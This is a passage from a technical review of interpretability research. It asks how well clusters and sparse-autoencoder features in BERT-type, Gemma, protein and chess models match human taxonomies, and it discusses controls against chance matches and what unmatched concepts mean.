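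| Chunk tags (a word's place in a phrase) | 63 |
| WordNet | 39 |
| First word in the sentence | 35 |
| Shared sequence of letters | 20 |
| LIWC | 15 |
| Shared suffix | 5 |

A cluster can match several classifications, so the rows can't be added up. When the researchers merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse classes, such as noun and verb, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%.

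Annotators judged 243 of a random sample of 279 clusters (87%) to be meaningful, a far higher share than matched part-of-speech categories. Allowing for sampling error, the figure for all 1,000 clusters would be between 83% and 91%. Of the 174 labels the annotators produced, 152 were about meaning, such as kinds of celebrity or places in Germany, and only one was about syntax. A cluster of German places can count as a part-of-speech match because its members are all proper nouns, but that category leaves out what is most distinctive about the cluster. The part-of-speech figure therefore understates how many clusters make sense to people, and a match often describes a cluster poorly.

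The annotators' verdicts were not completely independent of the taxonomies. Alam and colleagues say that six linguists labelled BERT's clusters on a platform that can show annotators automatic labels from existing linguistic classifications. A linguist who sees "adjective" beside a puzzling list of words may be more likely to call the list meaningful. The annotators also judged that 142 of 187 clusters could join a neighbouring cluster to form a larger meaningful group, so stopping at 1,000 clusters had separated many words that people would put together.

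### Seven models compared

Sajjad and colleagues extended the comparison to seven twelve-layer models. They took ten occurrences of each of 25,000 different words from news text and formed 1,000 clusters in every layer. Their overall figure is the share of clusters that match at least one class in any of the classifications, averaged over the layers. "Cased" versions of BERT keep capital letters, while "uncased" versions convert them to lowercase.

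| Model | Any class | Any class, with coarse tags added | Part of speech, fine tags | Part of speech, coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% |
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% |

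The two multilingual models seem to have learned the most linguistics, and Sajjad and colleagues suggest that harder training makes a model learn more of it. But a good part of their lead comes from the way they split words. All these models break rare words into pieces, but a multilingual model's list of pieces has to cover many languages, so it breaks up more words, and into smaller pieces. Words that share a piece start out with similar vectors, so they tend to cluster together. The classifications included shared letter sequences, which alone accounted for matches in up to 48% of clusters. For instance, one cluster in BERT's second layer consists of words containing "ace". Linguists have no category for such words, so counting the cluster as a match with human concepts inflates the total.

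XLNet's clusters matched human ontologies least, although XLNet outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, so a closer match did not always mean a more capable model. Sajjad and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier finding that the quality of a translation model's output need not reflect how much linguistic knowledge it has learned. The models differ in training text and design, so the comparison cannot show that matching less helped XLNet.

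Durrani and colleagues trained BERT further to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In its final layers, the share of clusters matching a part of speech fell below 5%, and clusters appeared that contained words from only positive or only negative reviews. When they instead trained BERT to tag parts of speech, the share rose to about 84%, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the original model. The clusters came to reflect the distinctions each task rewarded, so a low match can mean that a model has specialised in something the taxonomy doesn't cover.

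### What the other clusters contained

The share of clusters that matched no human class ranged from 27.6% in XLM-R to 56.4% in XLNet. Sajjad and colleagues inspected some of these clusters and found that many combined several human classes. One contained the names of countries and regions together with the related adjectives, a recognisable group that mixes two parts of speech. Another contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings, and didn't match because the tags give each verb form its own class. A third contained verbs for mental processes.

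To see how common such mixtures were, they counted a cluster as matched if a combination of part-of-speech tags covered 90% of its words. In the cased BERT, 13% of clusters needed one tag, 11% needed two and 14% needed three. They concluded that combinations of three classes explain a majority of clusters, but their percentages for one, two and three tags add up to a majority only in the two multilingual models (60% and 65%). In the other five models, the total is between 38% and 45%.

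Combining tags also makes the test much easier to pass. Singular nouns, proper nouns and adjectives together make up a large part of the vocabulary of news text once function words are removed, so an arbitrary group of words could well pass with those three tags. Even a correct combination may leave out what connects the words. "Past, present and '-ing' forms" describes the grammar of the second cluster but omits the similarity of meaning that probably brought the verbs together. Sajjad and colleagues call such clusters novel concepts and say that explaining them would require richer labels or human annotators.

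Dalvi and colleagues divided BERT's unmatched clusters into three kinds. Some mixed categories, such as a cluster of singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. Others made sense to people but matched none of the classifications, such as a cluster of compound words, and the rest made no sense to people.

### One model, many percentages

Every figure in the next table is the share of BERT-base-cased clusters that match a part of speech.

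| Study | Layers | Tags and training | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajjad and colleagues | Average of all | Fine tags | 13% |
| Durrani and colleagues | Average of all | Fine tags | 17.6% |
| Durrani and colleagues | Best layer | Fine tags | 23% |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Last layer | Fine tags | 30% |
| Sajjad and colleagues | Average of all | Coarse tags | 42% |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Last layer | Nine coarse tags | 50% |
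| Durrani and colleagues | Best layer | Fine tags, after training BERT to tag | 84% |

The studies also used different texts and thresholds, so the choice of layer does not explain all of the difference between 13% and 30%. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* reports 87% for BERT's last layer, 83% for RoBERTa and 86% for XLM-R. These figures are close to the result for a BERT trained to tag parts of speech and far from any result for the original model. A reader who sees only "87% of BERT's concepts match a part of speech" could badly misjudge what BERT learns without that training.

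The kind of grouping changes from layer to layer. Shared letter sequences dominate the embedding layer, where the model looks up a starting vector for each piece of a word. Parts of speech and the other grammatical labels match best in the middle and higher layers. WordNet and LIWC have the most matches in the embedding layer and steadily fewer after the middle layers.

BERT's clusters match WordNet and LIWC labels less well in higher layers. The way the studies assigned the labels is a simpler explanation for this than BERT abandoning human word meanings, and Sajjad and colleagues give the same explanation. The studies took the labels straight from a word list, so "bank" got the same labels in every sentence. In the embedding layer "bank" also has the same vector in every sentence. Higher layers give it different vectors near rivers and near loans, which is an improvement, but matching against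 fixed labels doesn't count it as one. The studies also used only WordNet's broadest classes, 26 of them for nouns, and not the detailed hierarchy beneath. The 3.9% match with WordNet is therefore weak evidence about whether BERT learned that robins are birds and birds are animals.

The match score also depends on how broad the human classes are. Merging classes can never lower it, since a cluster that is 90% singular nouns is also at least 90% nouns. With a single class called "word", every cluster would match. Sajjad and colleagues take the rise in scores from fine to coarse tags as a sign that models learn a coarser grammar than linguists use. They may be right, but the rise is evidence about the model only if it is larger than the rise merging would produce for arbitrary groups.

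### Which formula the studies used

Sajjad and colleagues' printed formula divides by the size of the human class, but the rest of their paper confirms that they computed purity, which divides by the size of the cluster, as Dalvi and colleagues did. In an appendix, they say that a cluster containing only "good" and "great" would match "adjective" because more than 90% of the cluster's words are adjectives. If they had divided by the number of adjectives in the sample, that cluster would have scored close to zero. Another appendix refers to 90% of the words in the cluster, and Durrani and colleagues restate the formula so that it divides by the size of the first concept compared, which is the cluster. The reported percentages therefore show how uniform the clusters are, not whether any cluster contains a whole human class.

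### Taggers built on BERT

The BERT-based classifiers that labelled the news text were between 94.9% and 96.9% accurate on standard test data, so ordinary mistakes should not change the results much. But their mistakes may not be random. If BERT gives two unusual words similar vectors, a tagger built on BERT will tend to give them the same label even when their correct labels differ, which makes the cluster look purer than it is.

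This could also affect comparisons between models. *Analyzing Latent Concept in Pre-trained Transformer Models*, the documentation for the code that Sajjad and colleagues released, gives an example command that uses a tagger built on multilingual BERT. Of the seven models, multilingual BERT also has the highest match with part-of-speech tags. But XLM-R, a separate model, is only two percentage points behind, so mistakes shared by the tagger and multilingual BERT are unlikely to be the main reason for the high score. Repeating the count on hand-labelled text would show whether they raised it.

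### How often luck produces a match

A group of words chosen at random can also reach 90% purity. Suppose that a class contains a share $p$ of all words and that a group has $n$ words drawn independently. The probability that the group matches is

$$\sum_{k\ge 0.9n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

$p$ could be high for a broad class such as "noun", because the studies removed function words and news text contains many names. The table compares a class containing 70% of words with one containing 40%.

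| Words in the group | Class with 70% of words | Class with 40% of words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 17% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 3.5% | under 0.001% |
| 50 | 0.07% | under 0.001% |

Luck is therefore a serious problem for small clusters and broad classes, and a minor one otherwise. Sajjad and colleagues noticed part of this problem when one standard technique for choosing the number of clusters kept favouring more of them, many with fewer than five words. They warned that this gave "high but wrong alignment scores". Another technique favoured only ten clusters. Durrani and colleagues considered only clusters with more than five different words, but this only partly solves the problem. With their 95% threshold, a random group of six words would still have a 12% chance of matching a class that contains 70% of words.

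The calculation assumes independent draws, but occurrences of the same word usually have the same part of speech and similar vectors. Suppose a cluster of 20 occurrences consists of two words, ten times each. If the occurrences were independent, the chance of a match with the larger class would be 3.5%. But there are only two draws, and the chance that both words are nouns is 49%. Researchers should therefore count different words, not occurrences.

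Even counted that way, luck cannot explain most of the matches Dalvi and colleagues found. Their clusters contained 210 occurrences on average, and no word appeared in the sample more than ten times, so an average cluster had at least 21 different words. A random group of 21 words would match a class containing 70% of the words about 2.7% of the time, far below the 50% match rate they observed for coarse tags. Cluster sizes vary, so small clusters could add more chance matches than this estimate suggests.

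Shuffling the labels would give an exact answer. The researcher keeps the clusters unchanged, swaps labels between words so that all occurrences of a word move together, and counts the matches again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how many matches result from the sizes of the clusters and classes alone. It also accounts for each cluster having dozens of classes it could match.

### Static and untrained controls

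Clusters may match human categories better than chance for reasons that have little to do with what the model computes. English words ending in "-ly" are mostly adverbs, and many ending in "-ed" are past-tense verbs, so a program that grouped words by spelling would match parts of speech quite well. To rule this out, researchers can run the same comparison on static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence.

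Michael and colleagues compared static vectors from BERT's embedding layer with the full model. For named entities, the static vectors had an F1 of 0.26, against 0.50 for the full model, so much of the match depended on context. For semantic roles, however, the static vectors scored 0.26 and the full model 0.24. The researchers also calculated how much more often two human labels shared a subclass than chance would predict. By this measure, the static vectors contained almost no information about the labels. Their F1 was respectable because most phrases fell into a few large groups, which gives high coverage. A score corrected for chance is therefore a better basis for comparison than F1 alone.

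The BERT clustering studies also report results for the embedding layer, which serves as a rough static control. Part-of-speech matches are rare there and increase in later layers, which suggests that they depend on how BERT uses context. The embedding layer matches WordNet best, so those matches need only the vector that BERT looks up for each word.

A second control is an untrained network with the same design. Heap and colleagues provide the best evidence on this for language models, although they tested generated descriptions of SAE features rather than matches with a taxonomy. They either replaced every parameter with random numbers, replaced everything except the vectors for individual words, or used the model as it was before training. The descriptions often fitted features from these randomised networks about as well as features from trained ones, but the randomised networks' features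 mostly responded to one or a few words.

This suggests that if someone matched clusters from an untrained network to a taxonomy, repeated occurrences of a word would probably stay close together, because even random layers turn similar inputs into similar outputs. Clusters dominated by one or two words would then be pure, and a researcher who counted occurrences would report many matches. Counting different words instead should remove most of these. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the rest of the network would show how many matches the vectors produce by themselves. Trained and untrained networks would sometimes still differ under such a control. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

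In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they chose the direction that each feature adds to the rebuilt vector at random and kept it fixed during training. In another, they did the same with the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a third, they let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. They trained everything else as usual, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google released in 2024. The partly random SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, which tests how well individual features pick out known concepts such as sentiment, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. When a language model described the features, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90.

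Sparse probing is the closest of these tests to matching a taxonomy. An SAE can evidently score well on it without having learned the right directions. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track almost any familiar concept that the model's activity contains. The result does not imply that the concept is missing from the model, since the model was fully trained.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. Yet these SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. If real models are similar, the features that match human classes may be disproportionately common, and rarer concepts may never appear among the features to be matched.

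### Newer models

Some later studies compare newer language models with human categories, but the ones below do not count pure clusters as the BERT studies did. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) comes closest. It used K-means to cluster 1,049 items in more than 40 models, setting the number of clusters to the number of human categories. Its score corrects for chance, so random groups would average zero. Every model agreed with the human categories significantly more than chance, but models of BERT's type did as well as or better than text-generating models up to 100 times larger. As with XLNet, a more capable model did not necessarily match better. Most models also correlated only weakly with people's judgements of how typical an item is of its category.

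Other researchers use SAE features to find equivalent classes in two formal ontologies. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, tested this on 2024 models from Google and Meta. For example, the ontology NELL has a class called "trainstation", and the task is to find its counterpart, "RailwayStation", among the classes of DBpedia. Their method works like this:

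1. Give the language model each class with some context, such as examples of its members.
2. Record which SAE features are active on the class's name, and average their activity.
3. Multiply each feature by a weight that is larger for rarer features. With $N$ classes, of which $d$ activate the feature, the weight is $\log\frac{N}{1+d}$.
4. Rank the candidates in the other ontology by how similar their weighted features are.

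In a set of 1,000 classes, a feature active on 9 gets a weight of 4.6, while one active on 499 gets 0.7. For "trainstation", two features, one for railroads and one for stations, supplied 93% of the similarity to the right answer.

The table shows average scores for Gemma 2 9B. A right answer scores 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. "Spelling" uses only the text, and "random features" replaces the SAE's learned features with random ones but keeps the weights.

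| Task | Spelling | Model's own vectors | Random features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL to DBpedia | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| YAGO to Wikidata | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.797 | 0.962 |
| Cancer terms to disease terms | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.692 | 0.817 |
| Chinese to English conference terms | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.533 | 0.754 |

In the controls, spelling alone was enough to get most of the 0.976 score, since equivalent classes often have similar names, and random features scored nearly as high as the learned ones. The translation task is more informative because spelling helps little there, and the learned features beat the random ones by a wide margin. The weights matter at least as much as the features. Without them, the SAE features scored only 0.404 on the Chinese task, worse than the model's own vectors. As in the dispute over phenetics, similarity depends on how much weight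 each trait gets.

These results show that the features together contain enough information to tell many human classes apart. They do not show that any single feature corresponds to a class, whereas the BERT studies tested whether individual clusters did. Yang and colleagues also look for the best candidate, which can exist even when the two representations are not very similar.

O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, got weaker results on ontologies about academic conferences. They turned each class into a short English description and recorded the SAE features it activated in Gemma 2 2B. Then they tested whether classes that experts had marked as equivalent activated similar features. The correlation was 0.09 for the briefer descriptions and 0.18 for the longer ones. It rose to between 0.20 and 0.39,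 depending on the language and the length, when they kept only the features that a machine translation of the description also activated, and averaged their activity. They suggest this removes features tied to English wording. The test had only 174 pairs of equivalent classes, so these figures are uncertain.

The remaining features also don't look like human concepts. For the class "Author", three features remained after the comparison with Chinese. Their automatic descriptions concern the fragment "Sant", numerical outputs and the letter "N". O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions don't fit the meaning of the class. The descriptions may be wrong, but anyone using them to match features to the ontology by name would not connect these three with authors.

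Granularity affects SAEs as well as clusters, since larger SAEs often split a broad concept into several narrow features. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building a hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each general feature has its own small SAE, which operates only when that feature is active. "Corgi" is then the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B's activity, one general feature responded to marriage, and narrower features beneath it responded to divorce and engagement.

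The hierarchical SAE reconstructed the model's activity more accurately than an ordinary one, which is some evidence that a hierarchy suits what the model has learned. But Muchane and colleagues required the features to form two levels, so the two levels are not evidence that the model's concepts form a tree like WordNet's. The grouping of narrow features under general ones is informative, because the training did not specify which would go where.

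Research on clustering has also continued, with less emphasis on taxonomies. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, which Sajjad co-wrote, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) replace clustering with a learned list of representative vectors, which needs much less memory than hierarchical clustering. They evaluate the resulting concepts mainly by how faithfully they account for the model's predictions and by how language models rate them. The method's clearest gains in faithfulness were in models that generate text, the type behind most current chatbots.

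## Whether unmatched concepts are discoveries or noise

In the seven language models that Sajjad and colleagues compared, between 28% and 56% of clusters matched no human class. Researchers who report only matches are discarding their most interesting results if many of these clusters are discoveries, but they lose little if most are noise. They can't tell which from the matching score, because discoveries and noise both score low.

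Suppose a feature in a protein model is active on 50 proteins that share no label. There are four main explanations, and different observations would support each.

| Explanation | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | The proteins bind zinc in a way that nobody has described | An experiment finds the binding |
| Combination of known classes | They are all enzymes from two known families | Membership of the two families predicts the feature's activity, and the feature predicts nothing more |
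| Gap in the taxonomy | Biologists know the family, but the database leaves it out | Another database or an article already groups the proteins |
| Artefact of the method | The proteins have nothing useful in common | The feature disappears with a new random seed, or appears just as often in an untrained model |

The explanations can overlap, since a combination of familiar classes is a discovery if nobody had realised that the classes belong together. New knowledge is harder to confirm than a gap in the taxonomy, because researchers need evidence that nobody already knew about the group, whereas to confirm a gap they only need to find someone who did.

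### Protein features and missing labels

A protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in the chains that make up proteins. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta. This version has 8 million parameters and six layers. The SAEs expanded the 320 neurons in each layer into 10,240 features, which Simon and Zou compared with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and structural motifs.

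Many features were much finer than the Swiss-Prot concepts. One responded to just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It had a purity of 100%, but the relevant region of each enzyme is hundreds of amino acids long, so its coverage was only 1.1% and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a whole region as covered if the feature was correctly active anywhere in it:

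$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{regions with at least one correct activation}}{\text{all regions of that class}} .$$

The feature was active in every tyrosine recombinase in the test set, so its coverage and F1 both rose to 1.

A feature matched a concept if this adjusted F1 passed a threshold of 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, and together they covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons in a layer matched, covering 15 concepts.

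Such a lenient definition of coverage could produce matches by luck. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's parameters and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a biological concept, although hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid, which a network can detect directly from its input. The biological matches therefore depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

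This control supports the matched features but provides little evidence about the others, and fewer than 20% of features across the layers had Swiss-Prot labels. Simon and Zou may also have favoured known concepts when they selected SAEs. They trained 20 for each layer and kept the one that matched Swiss-Prot best, so they could have discarded one with more interesting unmatched features.

To look beyond the labels, Simon and Zou grouped features with similar directions in the model's activity. One group without Swiss-Prot labels responded to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Biochemists have known about these enzymes for decades, so the group reflected a gap in the labels, not a new kind of protein. Most of the proteins had a written description of this function in the database but no labelled binding sites. One had labelled sites for a sugar compound and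 for magnesium, next to the positions where a feature was active. Simon and Zou used this protein to propose sites in the others, which would be new facts about those proteins if experiments confirmed them.

They had firmer evidence for two corrections to the database. A feature that normally responds to the Nudix box, a short pattern in one family of enzymes, was strongly active in a protein without that label. InterPro, which combines several protein databases, lists a Nudix motif for that protein. Another feature led them to a missing label for a peptidase S1 domain, which is found in a family of enzymes that cut proteins. InterPro confirms that each protein contains the pattern, but not that the feature was active at the pattern's location. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) extended the search to more than 20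 sources of labels and identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies parts of proteins by structure.

These corrections show how a good feature can end up unmatched, but they are not examples of unmatched concepts turning out to be real, because the Nudix and peptidase features had already matched human classes. If a feature is active on 20 proteins from one family but curators have labelled only 9 of them, its measured purity is 45%, although its true purity is 100%.

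Some catalogues are so short that most features could not match them. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 short functional patterns by 2025, because finding each one takes a lot of laboratory work.

### Larger models and finer descriptions

A human class may also lack a matching feature because the model is too small to have learned it. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) compared the 8-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2. Of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, the larger model's features matched 233 (48.9%), while the smaller model's matched 72 or 95 (15.1% or 20.0%), depending on the type of sparse autoencoder. The improvement was greatest for domains, the large units from which proteins are built.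 The larger model's features matched about 76% of domains, but no more than 16% of short motifs.

Even so, Parsan and colleagues found at most 2,677 matching pairs of features and concepts among the larger model's 20,480 features, so at least 87% of the features matched no concept. A better model can thus have features that match much more of a human taxonomy and still have thousands that match nothing in it.

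The choice of SAE also affects how many concepts are matched. Simon and Zou matched 33% of their concepts in the same small model where Parsan and colleagues matched no more than 20%. The lists of concepts differed slightly, but a missing match in one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, described features by measurements instead of classes. For each amino acid, they calculated 44 numbers from the surrounding stretch of 21 amino acids, mainly about how the folded protein chain bends, twists and comes close to itself. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where a feature would be active. In the fourth layer of the small ESM-2, the predictions were significantly better than chance for 93% of features, compared with 61% for predictions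 based on InterPro labels for particular parts of a protein.

However, most of the geometric predictions were weak. Only 18% of the geometrically annotated features in that layer scored above 0.3, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.01 and perfect prediction scores 1. Shape is at best a small part of what the other features respond to.

Geometry was more useful for telling apart features with the same label. Four features matched one InterPro domain, but each was active in a different part of it. In the fourth layer, geometry could distinguish 78% of the features that shared a label. The human classes were too coarse for these features, just as the tag for cardinal numbers was too coarse for BERT.

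Researchers can also use shape to check features on proteins that nobody has labelled. Biologists know many proteins only from DNA in environmental samples such as soil and seawater. For 376 of the 10,240 features in the fourth layer, the geometric patterns from labelled proteins also predicted the features' activity well in these unlabelled ones. Silberg and colleagues used a different method and found 615 features that consistently picked out similar structures in such proteins. Noise would be unlikely to produce these results, so these features probably aren't artefacts, even those without names.

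Setlur and colleagues risk some circularity because they mostly used protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold, which also learned from protein data. They acknowledge this and checked a small subset against structures from experiments. They also switched off 200 features one at a time. For a significant proportion of these, ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids touch changed more in the expected way than they did for comparison features.

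Another approach avoids unmatched features by describing every feature. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 wrote a biological description for each of 16,384 features in a protein model with 6 billion parameters. But a feature can have a description without being meaningful. Simon and Zou tested descriptions written by Claude by asking Claude to predict how active 1,200 features would be in new proteins, and found a median correlation of 0.72 with the true values. The accuracy of a description hardly depended on how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot. One well-described feature responded to a spiral structure, the hexapeptide beta helix, that Swiss-Prot does not label. Claude used database information about the proteins both to write the descriptions and to make the predictions, so this test favours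 features that existing biology can describe.

### New concepts in chess

Chess makes new knowledge easier to identify, because books and past games record what people know and strong programs can be used to judge a new idea. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human concepts could still be calculated from its activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the same program for concepts that people lack.

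Some evidence suggests that such concepts might exist. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess program in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They identified human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from early layers but only 50% to 65% from deeper ones. The deeper layers might contain the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, so this result alone doesn't show that they contain new ones.

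Schut and colleagues began with positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had probably learned something there that the weaker one had not. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores possible continuations and chooses the most promising. For each position, Schut and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activity that was higher throughout the chosen continuation than throughout inferior ones:

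$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every }t\le T .$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activity after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activity at the same point in a worse one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ tends to give a direction with few nonzero coordinates. A direction of all zeros meets the condition trivially, so it must be excluded. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

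This gave many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. Two filters reduced the number:

1. **Can another network learn it?** Schut and colleagues found other positions that met the same conditions and used them as examples of the concept. For a student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
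2. **Is it absent from human games?** They tried to rebuild the concept's direction from patterns of activity that arise in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns that arise in AlphaZero's own games.

If $u_i^{h}$ are the main patterns from human games and $u_i^{a}$ those from AlphaZero's games, the novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Bigr\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Bigl\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

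A positive score means AlphaZero's patterns rebuild the concept more accurately. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every number of patterns $k$ they tried.

The teaching filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remainder. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. The directions came from AlphaZero's games, which gives its patterns an advantage even for ideas that people know but seldom play.

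Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table gives the number of puzzles in which they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
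| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If improvement and decline were equally likely, the chance of at least 8 improvements among the 10 scores that changed would be about 5%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these results. If the error were 0.3, the gain would still be more than twice as large.

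A bigger problem is that the grandmasters, unlike the student network, did not study random AlphaZero positions for comparison, so they may only have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas. They present the study as a proof of concept and recommend a larger one.

One of the concepts shows how hard it is to separate new knowledge from a combination of old ideas. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, this weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination surprised the grandmaster. He solved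 none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the concept's examples had in common, so people can evidently begin to use a concept before anyone can define it.

### Testing the taxonomy for a missing category

A mismatch could count against the taxonomy instead of the concept if there were an independent sign that the taxonomy was incomplete. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for such a sign in the relations between concepts already in the taxonomy.

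They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a diver who goes straight down into the ocean gets closer to both poles. Depth is not one of the person's two concepts, but it disrupts the relation expected between them.

Parisini and colleagues turn this into a rule about signs. Two quantities have a positive relation if they rise together and a negative one if one rises as the other falls. Depth has a negative relation with each distance. If depth were all that mattered, both distances would shrink together as it increased, so their relation would be positive. Yet on the surface it is negative. In general, an unlisted feature $j$ frustrates two listed concepts if

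$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{12})\ne\operatorname{sign}(S_{1j}S_{2j}),$$

where $Z_{12}$ is the similarity between the listed concepts, and $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ are their similarities to the feature. If $Z_{12}$ is −0.4 and the other two are −0.6 and −0.5, the product is +0.3, so the signs conflict. The amount of frustration is the size of this product, 0.3, for whichever conflicting feature makes it largest.

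The listed concepts come from a concept bottleneck model, which must make every prediction through concepts people chose. The unlisted features come from an SAE. To measure similarity, Parisini and colleagues gave most weight to the directions that affected another network's answer when that network was uncertain. In 50 simulations, frustration was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one by this measure (p = 0.005), but the difference was not significant by unweighted similarity. In a larger set of simulations, frustration made the bottleneck model less accurate without making the task harder for an unrestricted network.

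They also ran two tests on real data. In the first, a model had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using positive and negative sentiment, but not sentiment intensity, which tends to rise with both. In the second, a model had to distinguish gulls from terns in photographs using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, but not a solid wing pattern. In both tests, frustration between the two listed concepts was higher when the third concept was missing than when the researchers added it (p = 0.0488 each time).

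This is thin evidence. Each p-value came from ten rounds of training on heavily overlapping parts of the same dataset, so the rounds were not independent. More importantly, people had already named the missing concept in both tests. The researchers selected three concepts with conflicting signs, withheld one and checked whether the measure responded. They have not yet used it to find a category that nobody had thought of.

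Conflicting signs can also occur when nothing important is missing. In a household with a fixed budget, spending more on rent, food or travel leaves less for the other two. All three relations are negative, so travel would frustrate rent and food, but there is no contradiction to resolve. Frustration is a reason to look for a missing category, but researchers still have to find out whether adding one helps.

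### Who confirmed the unmatched concepts

Most of the unmatched protein features that researchers could explain were already known to biologists. These included glycosyltransferases and the hexapeptide beta helix, and the missing Nudix and peptidase labels were in another database. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports candidate amino acids for making small antibodies more stable in heat, some of them previously uncharacterised. It adds that interpreting features still depends heavily on experts. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat predictive features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms, which seems right until someone tests them experimentally.

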